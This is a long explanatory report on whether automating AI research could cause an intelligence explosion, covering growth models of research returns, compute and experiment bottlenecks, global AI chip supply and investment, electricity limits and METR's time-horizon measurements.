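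The returns to software research equal λ/β. To see why, suppose people do the research and their number grows steadily. The percentage growth rate of A is δ × L^λ × A^(−β), which stays constant only if L^λ and A^β grow at the same rate. A must then double λ/β times each time L doubles.

Researchers use the letter r for two different quantities. Ord uses it for the power 1 + λ − β, while others use it for the ratio λ/β. Both exceed one when λ is larger than β, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But their values usually differ. In the example where λ is 0.8 and β is 0.5, the power is 1.3 and the ratio is 1.6.

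Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, extend this reasoning to models with many steps. They measure each step by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of its elasticities, and growth accelerates if the strengths of all the loops sum to more than one. In the model above, the direct effect of A on further discoveries contributes 1 − β and the effect through AI researchers contributes λ. Because the elasticities multiply, one weak step can make the whole loop weak. If better algorithms raise ability with an elasticity of 0.5, and ability raises the pace of research with an elasticity of 0.5, the loop has a strength of 0.25.

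### A case that slows down and a case that speeds up

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a worked example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. The first two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. Each further doubling needs three times as many papers as the last in one version of the example, and one and a half times as many in the other.

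| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers needed if they triple | Months taken | Papers needed if they rise by half | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Ideas get harder to find in both versions, but progress slows only if they get harder faster than the workforce grows. If the number of papers triples each time, returns are about 0.6 and progress slows. If the number exactly doubles, returns are one and every doubling takes two months. If it rises by half, returns are about 1.7, and all the doublings would fit into eight months if the pattern never broke.

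Returns of exactly one seem like an unlikely coincidence, but Eth and Davidson suggest that people could produce something similar by putting up barriers whenever progress seemed too fast and removing them when it seemed too slow, much as governments did with COVID-19 restrictions.

Progress that slows can still be very fast at first. Suppose the first doubling after full automation takes 30 days. With returns of 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves 32-fold in about ten months. With returns of 3, the next four take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and the same improvement takes about two and a half months. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare the slower case to the present yearly growth in AI capacity, including the contribution of new chips. But the slower case would start from systems that can already do all AI research, so returns below one would offer little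 protection in the first year.

### Estimates of the returns

Before AI does all the research, researchers can estimate the returns by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth of human research effort. Eth and Davidson drew mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends.

| Field | Central estimate of returns |
|---|---|
| Chess programs | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a method for planning problems) | 1.1 |
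| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

They considered image recognition the most relevant of these fields. Epoch measured research effort there by the number of researchers, and its estimates ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. The figure for algorithms in general is much cruder. It is the typical yearly gain in efficiency, 28%, divided by a growth rate of about 7% in American programming jobs and computer science degrees.

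Eth and Davidson then raised the estimate to account for gains that these data miss. Improvements made after the main training run can multiply the gains from better training, which might double the returns, and new abilities might double them again. Their best guess became about 1 to 4. But compute was growing quickly throughout the historical period, and the extra chips may have caused some of the progress, so they cut the range to about 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed compute. They concluded that accelerating progress was fairly likely. However, the adjustments are informed guesses, and each is large enough to move the estimate across the threshold for accelerating progress.

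One weakness of this approach is that it adds up research labour as if enough weak researchers could replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that, on this assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates capability, the share of research tasks AI can do at all, from efficiency, the amount of work each unit of compute does on those tasks.

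Progress accelerates in this model only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks. The remaining human work limits progress less in this model than under Amdahl's law, which caps the speed-up at tenfold if AI does nine tenths of the work instantly. Under Tadepalli's assumption about the extent to which extra work on some tasks can make up for less on others, the cap in the same case is more than three hundredfold.

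Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. The 95% ranges are 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52, so either return could be below one. Progress accelerated in 49% of simulations that drew values for the uncertain inputs. The speed of efficiency gains mattered most. Progress never accelerated in the fifth of simulations with the slowest gains, but it accelerated in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Existing estimates of that speed differ by a factor of about ten.

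Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough today. They measure ability on an index that Epoch AI compiles from many tests, and calculate that for the loop to be strong enough, each one-point rise would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9% since the arrival of coding agents, AI systems that write and run code by themselves, but they also find that the effect has been growing. Their calculation is compatible with Tadepalli's, because today's loop can be too weak even if a loop with more automation would be strong enough. Both put AI close enough to the dividing line that better data could change the conclusion.

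### Chips and money in the model

These estimates hold compute fixed to isolate the effect of software. But AI could also help design chips, and income from AI could pay for more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both effects. In its model, progress in one field of research helps other fields, and higher economic output funds more research in all of them. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

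A simplified version of the equation shows how a feedback loop too weak to accelerate progress alone can do so in combination with others. If λ is 1 and β is 1.25, returns to software research are 0.8 and the power is 0.75, so progress slows when compute is fixed. But if each doubling of software efficiency also leads to 23% more compute, through better chip designs and higher revenue, research labour grows in proportion to A^1.3 instead of A. The power then rises to 1.05, and progress accelerates.

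In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed that software research was fully automated, along with 5% of the work in other sectors. The model reached a singularity within six years. This result held despite tasks that AI could not yet do, provided that automation spread to them quickly enough. The result depends heavily on that condition, and many sceptics expect automation to be slow.

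Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives the chance that each loop, acting alone, would sustain acceleration: about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These figures are the judgements of people who work on the question, not results of the equations. The loops that Forethought considers most likely to sustain acceleration are also the slowest, because they need new factories and equipment.

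### Why infinity needs ever shorter rounds

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, as if every small gain immediately helped produce the next. In practice, feedback comes in rounds, because a new model must be designed, trained and tested before it can do any research. Ord shows that this changes what kind of growth is possible.

Suppose that ability starts at 1 and rises in each round by the square of its current level. It goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. This is far faster than exponential growth, but every number in the series is finite. In the continuous version, where ability grows at a rate equal to its square, it reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each round instead takes a fixed time, only a finite number of rounds can take place before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so ability cannot reach infinity in finite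 time.

According to Ord, growth reaches infinity in finite time only if it meets two conditions:

- **The Zeno condition.** Rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Rounds of half a year, a quarter, an eighth and so on all fit into one year. Rounds of one year, a half, a third and a quarter do not shorten fast enough, because their total length eventually exceeds any number of years.
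- **The boundlessness condition.** The gains from all the rounds must add up to more than any fixed number. Adding one unit in every round is enough.

Neither condition can make up for the other. If the rounds shorten too slowly, even enormous gains per round don't help, though small gains are enough when the rounds shorten quickly. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a case that meets both conditions. If AI did the work behind Moore's law, each doubling of computer speed would halve the time to the next one. Successive doublings would take two years, one year, half a year and so on, and speed would become infinite after four years.

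The time each round of AI development takes is unlikely to shrink towards zero. Ord notes that replacing the most advanced chip manufacturing method takes decades and improving the main phase of training takes months. AI systems can rewrite the software around a model in seconds, but this software is a small part of what makes a model good at research, so the gains would soon run out. He therefore expects strong feedback to normally produce super-exponential growth without a singularity. Growth of 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after would be super-exponential, but it would not show that a singularity was coming.

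Ord also describes how such a period might end. At first, people do the research and AI grows exponentially. As AI takes over, the time between generations shortens from human towards machine timescales, and growth becomes super-exponential. Once that time reaches its minimum, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate, if each generation still improves ability by the same percentage. Finally, ability approaches a ceiling, making the whole curve S-shaped. The laws of physics might set this ceiling, but growth might also level off much earlier because of the type of chip, the type of algorithm or a lack of training data.

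This is a strong argument against taking a calculated singularity date literally, including the six-year figure, but it gives much less reason to doubt the danger. If each round took three months, the series in the example would pass three million after 15 months. Ord adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade's worth of progress each year.

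### Experiments and fixed compute

AI systems that do research need chips both to run and to test their ideas. If the number of these systems grew a thousandfold while the chips for experiments stayed the same, most of them might be unable to test their ideas. How much this matters depends on whether reasoning can replace experiments. Economists call two inputs substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, and complements if it cannot.

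In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu tried to measure whether research labour can substitute for compute in AI research, and got opposite answers from two models. In their main model, the two were strong substitutes, so a shortage of compute would not stop acceleration. The other model assumed that useful experiments must grow with the largest AI systems, which made compute and labour almost perfect complements, so extra labour would help little without more compute. More efficient software would not relieve the shortage, because an experiment at the largest possible scale by definition uses all the available chips. They had limited data on research compute and wages.

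*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, applies a similar correction to data from AI companies. If compute accounts for about two thirds of research input and labour for one third, extra AI researchers contribute a third as much as the simple model assumes. This cuts the effective returns to about a third of their value, which is below one.

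Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the compute that experiments need. If an efficient method could train a model as good as GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. Researchers can also use small experiments to predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its training compute. With so much research labour available, AI systems could also check each experiment for errors in advance and stop it as soon as the result was clear.

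In an online comment, Whitfill accepted part of this reply. When inputs are complements, the slowest-growing one limits progress. But if better software makes the supply of useful experiments grow explosively too, no input limits progress. The disagreement is therefore about whether researchers can learn what they need from experiments much smaller than the largest training runs.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch's objection that complements are common elsewhere in the economy, so a software-driven acceleration would probably last only until compute ran short. A reader of the version on the forum LessWrong replies with a thought experiment. If AI companies had their present staff but only an abacus to calculate with, the same formula would imply that modern chips could speed up their progress by only about four times, which is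 absurd. The formula may fit small changes but fail badly over the huge changes that matter here. That weakens the case for a fixed cap on the speed-up, but it doesn't show that compute would be plentiful enough.

### Training time and teamwork

Training a leading model takes months, and the new model cannot contribute to AI research until it is trained. Eth and Davidson reply that developers could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times more efficient, a developer could cut the run to a third of its length and still use ten times as much effective compute. They also note that some improvements, such as better instructions or tools for an existing model, need no long training run. They expect training time to delay an acceleration but not prevent it. This fits Ord's result, since a minimum training time rules out a singularity but still allows super-exponential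 growth.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a broader objection to standard models, which assume that enough researchers could make progress arbitrarily fast. No number of engineers could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them in sequence. AI research has similar limits. Some computations must wait for the results of earlier ones, and a million AI researchers are useful only if they can combine what they learn and avoid repeating each other's work.

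Jones's λ only partly captures this, because it reduces the benefit of each doubling in researchers by a constant proportion and sets no maximum. Trammell instead assumes that technology determines how much research can usefully happen at once. If that limit rises as fast as the number of AI researchers, the usual results hold. If it rises more slowly but still faster than technology as a whole, growth still explodes, but later. If it only keeps up with ordinary exponential growth, automation can raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

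AI systems have some advantages over people here, because they can share code, records and context immediately and don't need years to train new colleagues. But copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell remarks that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. The argument weakens every estimate based on past returns. High past returns would no longer be enough to predict an explosion, though low ones would still count against it. Hardly anyone has measured how quickly the capacity for parallel research grows.

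### Power supply

Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, derive limits on the speed of improvement from limits on electricity, cooling and data movement. Every computation needs some energy, so a site with a fixed power supply can do only a limited amount of computation per second. If this sets a maximum speed of improvement, ability cannot reach infinity in finite time, even if the feedback would otherwise have a power above one.

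A maximum speed doesn't set a maximum level, though, because ability moving at a fixed top speed would continue to rise in a straight line, possibly a steep one. A fixed power supply also doesn't prevent a software loop, because more efficient software gets more research out of the same electricity. The models with fixed compute already assume no new power. Power matters more for the loops that need new chips and data centres, but Cunningham and colleagues warn that shortages of power or capital could also slow progress in algorithms, since past progress came while compute was growing.

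Jafari and colleagues propose using power caps deliberately to keep growth within safe limits. Whether a cap would work depends on its size and on how much ability developers can get from each unit of power, which their theorem does not determine.

### What the models assume

Most of these models rest on Jones's equation, which he built for a whole economy where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. Applying it to a research workforce that grows a thousandfold in a short time means extrapolating far beyond the data. *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation* also questions whether the history of research proves that ideas get harder to find in general. When a product becomes too hard to improve, companies may switch to one with more room for improvement. Similarly, returns measured on one type of AI algorithm might not apply after researchers move to another.

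The models also treat λ and β as constants. Eth and Davidson expect returns to fall eventually, because software on fixed hardware has a physical limit at which more research would achieve nothing. Suppose returns start at 1.5. Progress would look the same at first whether they fall below one after three doublings of software efficiency, which gives a short burst of accelerating progress, or stay above one for thirty, which makes software about a billion times more efficient. Similarly, Ord finds that under his more general equations, measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion, though he still counts them as some evidence.

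It is also unclear what A should measure. Chess strength is usually measured in Elo ratings, and chess programs' ratings have risen roughly linearly. Measured by the odds that a program beats a fixed opponent, the same progress is exponential. In most mathematical models of AI, A measures software efficiency, which avoids this problem, but a more efficient system isn't necessarily able to do new things. Cunningham and colleagues warn that AI could become very good at improving algorithms while making much slower progress on the broader abilities that affect the economy.

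Several of the missing numbers can be measured. Ord suggests that AI companies report how long each round of development takes. Trammell proposes giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period, to find the point where extra agents only repeat each other's work. Ho and Whitfill want companies to randomly assign different compute budgets to research teams, which would show directly how much progress depends on experiments.

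## Growth in computing power and the money behind it

The supply of AI compute has multiplied every year since 2022, though many of the mathematical models hold it fixed. This supply is the best-documented part of the investment loop because listed companies have to report what they spend and earn.

### Estimating compute from chip sales

Nobody publishes a total for the world's AI compute, so Epoch AI estimates it from chip sales. For each quarter, it uses financial reports, company disclosures and analysts' figures to work out how many chips of each type the main designers sold. It then converts these sales into *H100-equivalents*, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia sold an estimated 541,000 of its newer B300 chips at about $43,000 each. A B300 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, so these sales added 1.37 million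 H100-equivalents to the total.

The true number of B300s could plausibly be from 461,000 to 638,000. The estimates for Huawei and Amazon are weaker, and Epoch labels some of the Amazon estimates "more speculative".

The method counts all chips sold, including those not yet installed. Companies had bought about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), about 16 million of them were running by then if installation takes three months, and about 12 million if it takes six.

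### The stock follows the additions

Epoch's best-known figure is that total computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022 (90% range 2.7 to 4.1), doubling every seven months. Epoch describes this as growth in all the compute sold so far, but it fitted the trend to the amount sold each quarter.

More recently, Josh You estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the AI computing capacity added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024.

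When additions slow down, growth in the stock slows down later. The first three rows of the table are sums of Epoch's estimates, and the last three assume that additions keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year. Amounts are in millions of H100-equivalents.

| Year | Added during the year | Stock at the end of the year | Growth of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1.3 | 1.6 | |
| 2024 | 5.3 | 6.9 | 4.4 times |
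| 2025 | 13.3 | 20.2 | 2.9 times |
| 2026 (assumed) | 33 | 53 | 2.65 times |
| 2027 (assumed) | 83 | 137 | 2.56 times |
| 2028 (assumed) | 208 | 344 | 2.52 times |

In 2024, companies bought more than three times as much compute as they already had, so the stock more than quadrupled. In 2025, they bought about twice as much as they had, and the stock almost tripled. If purchases keep growing by a factor of 2.5 each year, they will settle at one and a half times the existing stock, which will then grow by the same factor. If purchases instead stayed at 33 million a year after 2026, the stock would grow by 62% in 2027 and 38% in 2028.

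The growth figure for 2024 is probably too high, because the database includes AMD, Amazon and Huawei only from that year. Epoch expects the missing earlier data to matter little, but those three companies account for about a quarter of the compute in its figures for early 2024.

It is unclear whether additions are still slowing. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it is not statistically significant. Companies may have been waiting for Rubin, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Nvidia has started shipping them but had recorded no Rubin sales by the end of its July quarter. Other suppliers did not pause. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Broadcom, which produces Google's AI chips, doubled the compute it shipped in a single quarter of 2026. The new total of 2 million H100-equivalents is more than the database shows for 2022 and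 2023 combined.

### Measures that grew faster

Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year in which raw compute, measured in calculations per second, grew 2.6 times. An agent working on a long task has to keep rereading a large amount of earlier text and code, so its speed depends heavily on how quickly a chip can move data out of memory. In newer chips, memory speed has improved faster than raw speed.

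The computing power of the largest single data centre has also doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. The estimate is based on only ten record-holding data centres. When Epoch randomly varied the data to reflect its uncertainty, most of the results fell between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold a year.

The largest AI data center is currently Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with computing power equivalent to about 1.1 million H100 chips. Epoch expects no meaningfully larger site until the second half of 2027. Two sites more than three times the size of Colossus 2 should then open around the turn of the year and bring the record back to its trend. Data from only the months in between would show no growth, even though larger sites were already under construction.

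The two leading AI companies have increased their spending on compute faster than the industry as a whole. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the growth at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### How leading companies outgrow the total

OpenAI's compute grew about 17-fold in two years, from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million at the end of 2025, while the world's stock grew about 13-fold. A company's compute can grow faster than the world's for a while because others use most of the world's AI compute. Epoch estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only 15% to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and other kinds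 of AI.

Some of the leading AI companies' growth in computing power comes from taking over existing chips from other users, which does not add to the world's total. In 2026, for example, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI.

A company's share of the world's compute cannot exceed 100%, so this source of growth has to run out. Epoch imagines that the two leaders start with a combined 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples. Their share becomes 27% after one year, 36% after two and 84% after five. If the total grows only 2.5 times a year, their share would reach 100% in less than three and a half years.

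From then on, the leaders could grow only as fast as total computing power. Epoch calculates that the world would have to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year to keep up fourfold growth. It doesn't expect progress to stop at that point, since companies could still buy better chips and train new models with the compute they had. But the leading models have so far benefited from faster growth in compute than the chip industry can sustain for long.

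### Revenue, cash flow and borrowing

Anthropic is the clearest case of AI revenue paying for more compute. In December 2025 it expected to lose $5.2 billion that year on revenue of $4.5 billion, even in projections that Epoch AI describes as optimistic. Its annualised revenue (current revenue scaled up to a full year) then rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was approaching $45 billion by May. Its compute spending reportedly doubled over the same months to about $6 billion a quarter, or $24 billion a year. Annualised revenue was therefore nearly twice compute spending, before staff and other costs.

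A short slowdown in this growth can be misleading. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted that Anthropic's revenue growth might have slowed from tenfold to sevenfold a year, but revenue then more than tripled in three months.

Most of the money for new data centres comes from large companies. Five of them, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, are called hyperscalers because of the size of their computing networks. Their capital spending, which covers buildings, chips and other equipment, reached $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, close to the $155.1 billion that Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) had projected in February. By July, analysts expected about $730 billion for the whole year, up from a forecast of $485 billion in January, according to The Next Web (2026). Official construction statistics show similar growth. Downing (2026) reports in *Spending on U.S. data center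 buildings hits record $85 billion annual pace* that American spending on data centre buildings, excluding servers, rose 73% in a year.

These companies spend far more than the AI developers earn, and they pay for much of it out of older businesses such as advertising, software and online retail, which are growing much more slowly than the spending. Hyperscalers' capital spending has grown by about 70% a year, while their operating cash flow, the cash a business generates before investment, has grown by about 23%. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Bad News for NVIDIA, Amazon, and Microsoft* (2026) puts the four largest companies' capital spending at 65% of operating cash flow in 2025 and about 90% in 2026. If both kept growing at the rates above, capital spending would reach about 124% of cash flow in 2027. In June, Epoch projected that the five companies' combined spending would overtake their cash flow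 in the third quarter of 2026.

The companies have already started to raise money elsewhere. Alphabet sold $84.75 billion of new shares in June, and Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to issue more than $400 billion of debt in 2026. Companies have also signed large leasing deals, which let them use a data centre without paying for it up front (FactSet, 2026). Amazon's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, fell from about $26 billion to $1.2 billion in a year, even though its operating cash flow rose by 30%.

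Running out of spare cash does not by itself stop the growth. After a case study of Anthropic in August, Epoch concluded in *The finances of AI* that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle for leading developers. But once a company has to borrow, its growth depends on persuading lenders that future AI revenue will repay them, whereas a company spending its own profits can keep building while investors have doubts.

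### Demand for tokens

That revenue depends on people wanting to use the compute. One measure of use is the number of *tokens* that models process. A token is a unit of text, usually a short word or part of a longer one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing about 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold. At those rates, the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year.

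To estimate supply, Epoch calculated how long Nvidia's recent chips take to process a request and generate an answer with a large open-weight model, and checked the results against 111 test runs. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could produce about 20 billion tokens a second for ordinary requests, but only 500 million for very long ones, such as those of an agent working through a large amount of code. Epoch estimated demand at between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. The chips could therefore meet demand for chatbots, but perhaps not for agents if every programmer who might want one used one.

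The demand figures are much less certain than the supply figures. They come mainly from token totals that Google and others have published, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those tokens came from small, cheap models. Better small models can reduce demand for computing power by replacing large ones, but they can also increase it by making new uses worthwhile.

Rising prices suggest a shortage of compute. The cost of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Anthropic reduced what customers could use at peak times. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) also reported that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet demand, despite record spending. A shortage holds back some users, but it makes each new chip more profitable to own. While the shortage lasts, lack of demand does not limit the investment loop.

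### When spending would reach a tenth of world output

Even with plenty of demand, spending cannot outgrow the economy forever. If a dollar buys 1.37 times as much compute each year as the year before, spending has to grow by a factor of about 1.8 a year (2.5 ÷ 1.37) for additions of compute to grow by a factor of 2.5. The 1.37 figure is slightly more optimistic than the improvement of about 30% a year that Epoch has observed.

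Epoch expected AI capital spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026. The table starts from that figure and assumes world output of $120 trillion, growing by 5% a year including inflation.

| End of year | Annual spending | Share of world output | Compute added per year (2026 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $1.0 trillion | 0.8% | 1 |
| 2027 | $1.8 trillion | 1.4% | 2.5 |
| 2028 | $3.3 trillion | 2.5% | 6 |
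| 2029 | $6.1 trillion | 4.4% | 16 |
| 2030 | $11.1 trillion | 7.6% | 39 |
| 2031 | $20.2 trillion | 13.2% | 98 |

AI spending would reach a tenth of world output around the middle of 2031. All investment, including houses, roads and factories, is about a quarter of world output, so AI would account for a large part of it. If spending then stayed at a tenth of world output, additions to computing power would grow by a factor of only about 1.4 a year and take almost two years to double.

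Small changes in growth rates don't move the date much. If chips improve by 30% a year instead of 37%, it comes about five months earlier. If spending keeps growing at the hyperscalers' 70% a year, additions grow by a factor of 2.3 a year instead of 2.5, and the date comes about eight months later.

If AI helped engineers double the compute per dollar every year, spending would need to grow by only 25% a year and would take about 14 years to reach a tenth of output. Much faster economic growth would also delay that point, and Epoch thinks nothing else could sustain the leading companies' fourfold growth. The calculation therefore gives a limit for the investment loop without help from the research loop.

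By mid-2031, however, the world would be adding about 60 times as much compute each year as in 2026, so there would be a very large increase before the economic limit took effect.

### Memory, packaging and electricity

Physical shortages could stop the growth sooner. An AI chip needs a processor and fast memory, which are joined in a process called advanced packaging. Epoch found that memory and packaging limited production in 2025, while there were enough processors.

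High-bandwidth memory, the type used in AI chips, is the largest expense in making them, and its share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% by May 2026. Three companies supply most of the world's memory chips, and the broker Jefferies expects a memory shortage to let them charge more, according to New Kerala's *AI Capex Boom Strains Hyperscalers' Cash Flow, DRAM Makers Gain Power* (2026). Growth in AI is therefore raising its own costs, but the supply of memory is already large. Epoch estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once if they are based on leading models, or billions if they are based on efficient open models.

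The evidence on packaging is more indirect. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's chips in the third quarter of its 2026 financial year than in the second. Packaging capacity very likely grew to allow this, unless Broadcom took capacity from other customers, so the packaging shortage that held back production in 2025 may have eased.

Electricity supply is harder to expand quickly. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that all the AI chips sold by then would need more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses (The Decoder, *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, 2026). By July, its estimate was in the tens of gigawatts. The 33 million H100-equivalents assumed for 2026 would draw about 18 gigawatts at the B300's efficiency, not counting cooling.

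More efficient chips reduce the power needed for a given amount of compute. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, while the record for compute has doubled every seven. Each watt at the record sites therefore supports about 1.4 times as much compute each year. If that continued and the compute added each year grew 2.5 times annually, the power added each year would have to grow by about 75% annually. The chips added in 2030 alone would need about 170 gigawatts, roughly a third of average US electricity consumption.

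The difficulty in powering data centres is getting enough power plants, grid connections and permits in time. The price of electricity is unlikely to be the obstacle. A typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run, so doubling the running costs for five years would add $4.5 billion, about 12% of the original investment.

Larger projects generally take longer, which could slow growth even without a shortage of any one input. In one scenario, Epoch AI assumes that each tenfold increase in the stock of computing power adds a year of delay. At 2.5 times a year, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, so an extra year would reduce growth to about 1.9 times a year.

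Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in 2025, examines compute, investment, data, hardware and energy, and concludes that existing trends in all of them could feasibly continue until 2030. The possible reasons it gives for a slowdown include shortages of chips or energy, regulation, and a loss of confidence among investors.

### Whether the growth is limiting itself

Growth was sixfold in 2023, an unusual year in which buyers rushed to adopt a new kind of product and a new chip. Since then, growth has been close to exponential, at 2.5-fold a year, with no clear change in the doubling time, so the slowdown after 2023 probably does not mark the top of an S-curve. The figures also show no sign of super-exponential growth, since additions took less than five months to double in 2023 and now take nine. If AI is already speeding up its own development, the effect has not yet appeared in the supply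 of chips.

However, growth has started to create forces that could stop it. Demand for AI chips has made memory more expensive, and the cost of data centres has used up most of the hyperscalers' spare cash. These forces come from the growth itself, so they meet the strict definition of self-limitation. So far they have made growth more expensive without measurably slowing it, perhaps because customers want more compute than they can get and investors are willing to pay for it.

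Investors could stop funding this growth long before spending reaches a tenth of world output. If AI revenue disappointed them, hyperscalers would have to cut spending to what their cash flow could support, and the growth would have limited itself. But the chips already bought would keep running, and developers could keep improving the software on them.

Sales over the next few quarters should help settle whether additions are still slowing. If Rubin chips bring growth back to at least 2.5 times a year, the recent weakness was a gap between chip generations. If growth stays lower once the new chips ship in volume, that would be the first good evidence since the boom began of a lasting slowdown.

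## Growth in ability and the speed-up of AI research

Chip sales can't show whether AI systems are speeding up their own development, because software can improve without extra chips. If they are, each year should bring a larger gain in ability than the year before. Two public measures track those gains across many models. In November 2026, outside assessors also used one leading company's internal data to assess how fast it is progressing.

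### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures ability by the length of the tasks a system can do. It first records how long skilled people take to do a large set of tasks, mostly in software. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the time people needed. The system's *time horizon* is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

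Suppose a system completes half of the tasks that take people four hours, so its time horizon is four hours. If its odds of success fall steadily as tasks get longer, it might complete 92% of 15-minute tasks, 77% of one-hour tasks and 23% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who needs it to succeed 80% of the time could use it only for tasks of up to about 48 minutes. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and the system may finish a four-hour task in minutes.

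Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the longest horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. It was about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's newest results for public models on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), citing the news site The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra have a horizon of about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

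The doubling time is more reliable than the individual horizons. Cotra gives a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's horizon. The range is wide because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long people would need for them, while the best systems already solve most of the shorter ones. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the results to allow for errors in the human times. An error as large as the usual difference between people could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every recalculation. If METR had overestimated all the human times by 50%, for example, every horizon would be too long, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would be wrong only if the error differed between short and long tasks, which could happen if METR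 gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers. ErnestScribbler could not check whether it did.

Some doublings in task length are also easier than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that half-hour tasks are barely harder for AI than two-minute ones. Outside that range, difficulty rises steadily with each doubling. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A system passing through the easy range would seem to leap ahead without having improved much. Today's best systems are far beyond that range, so this can't explain their latest doublings.

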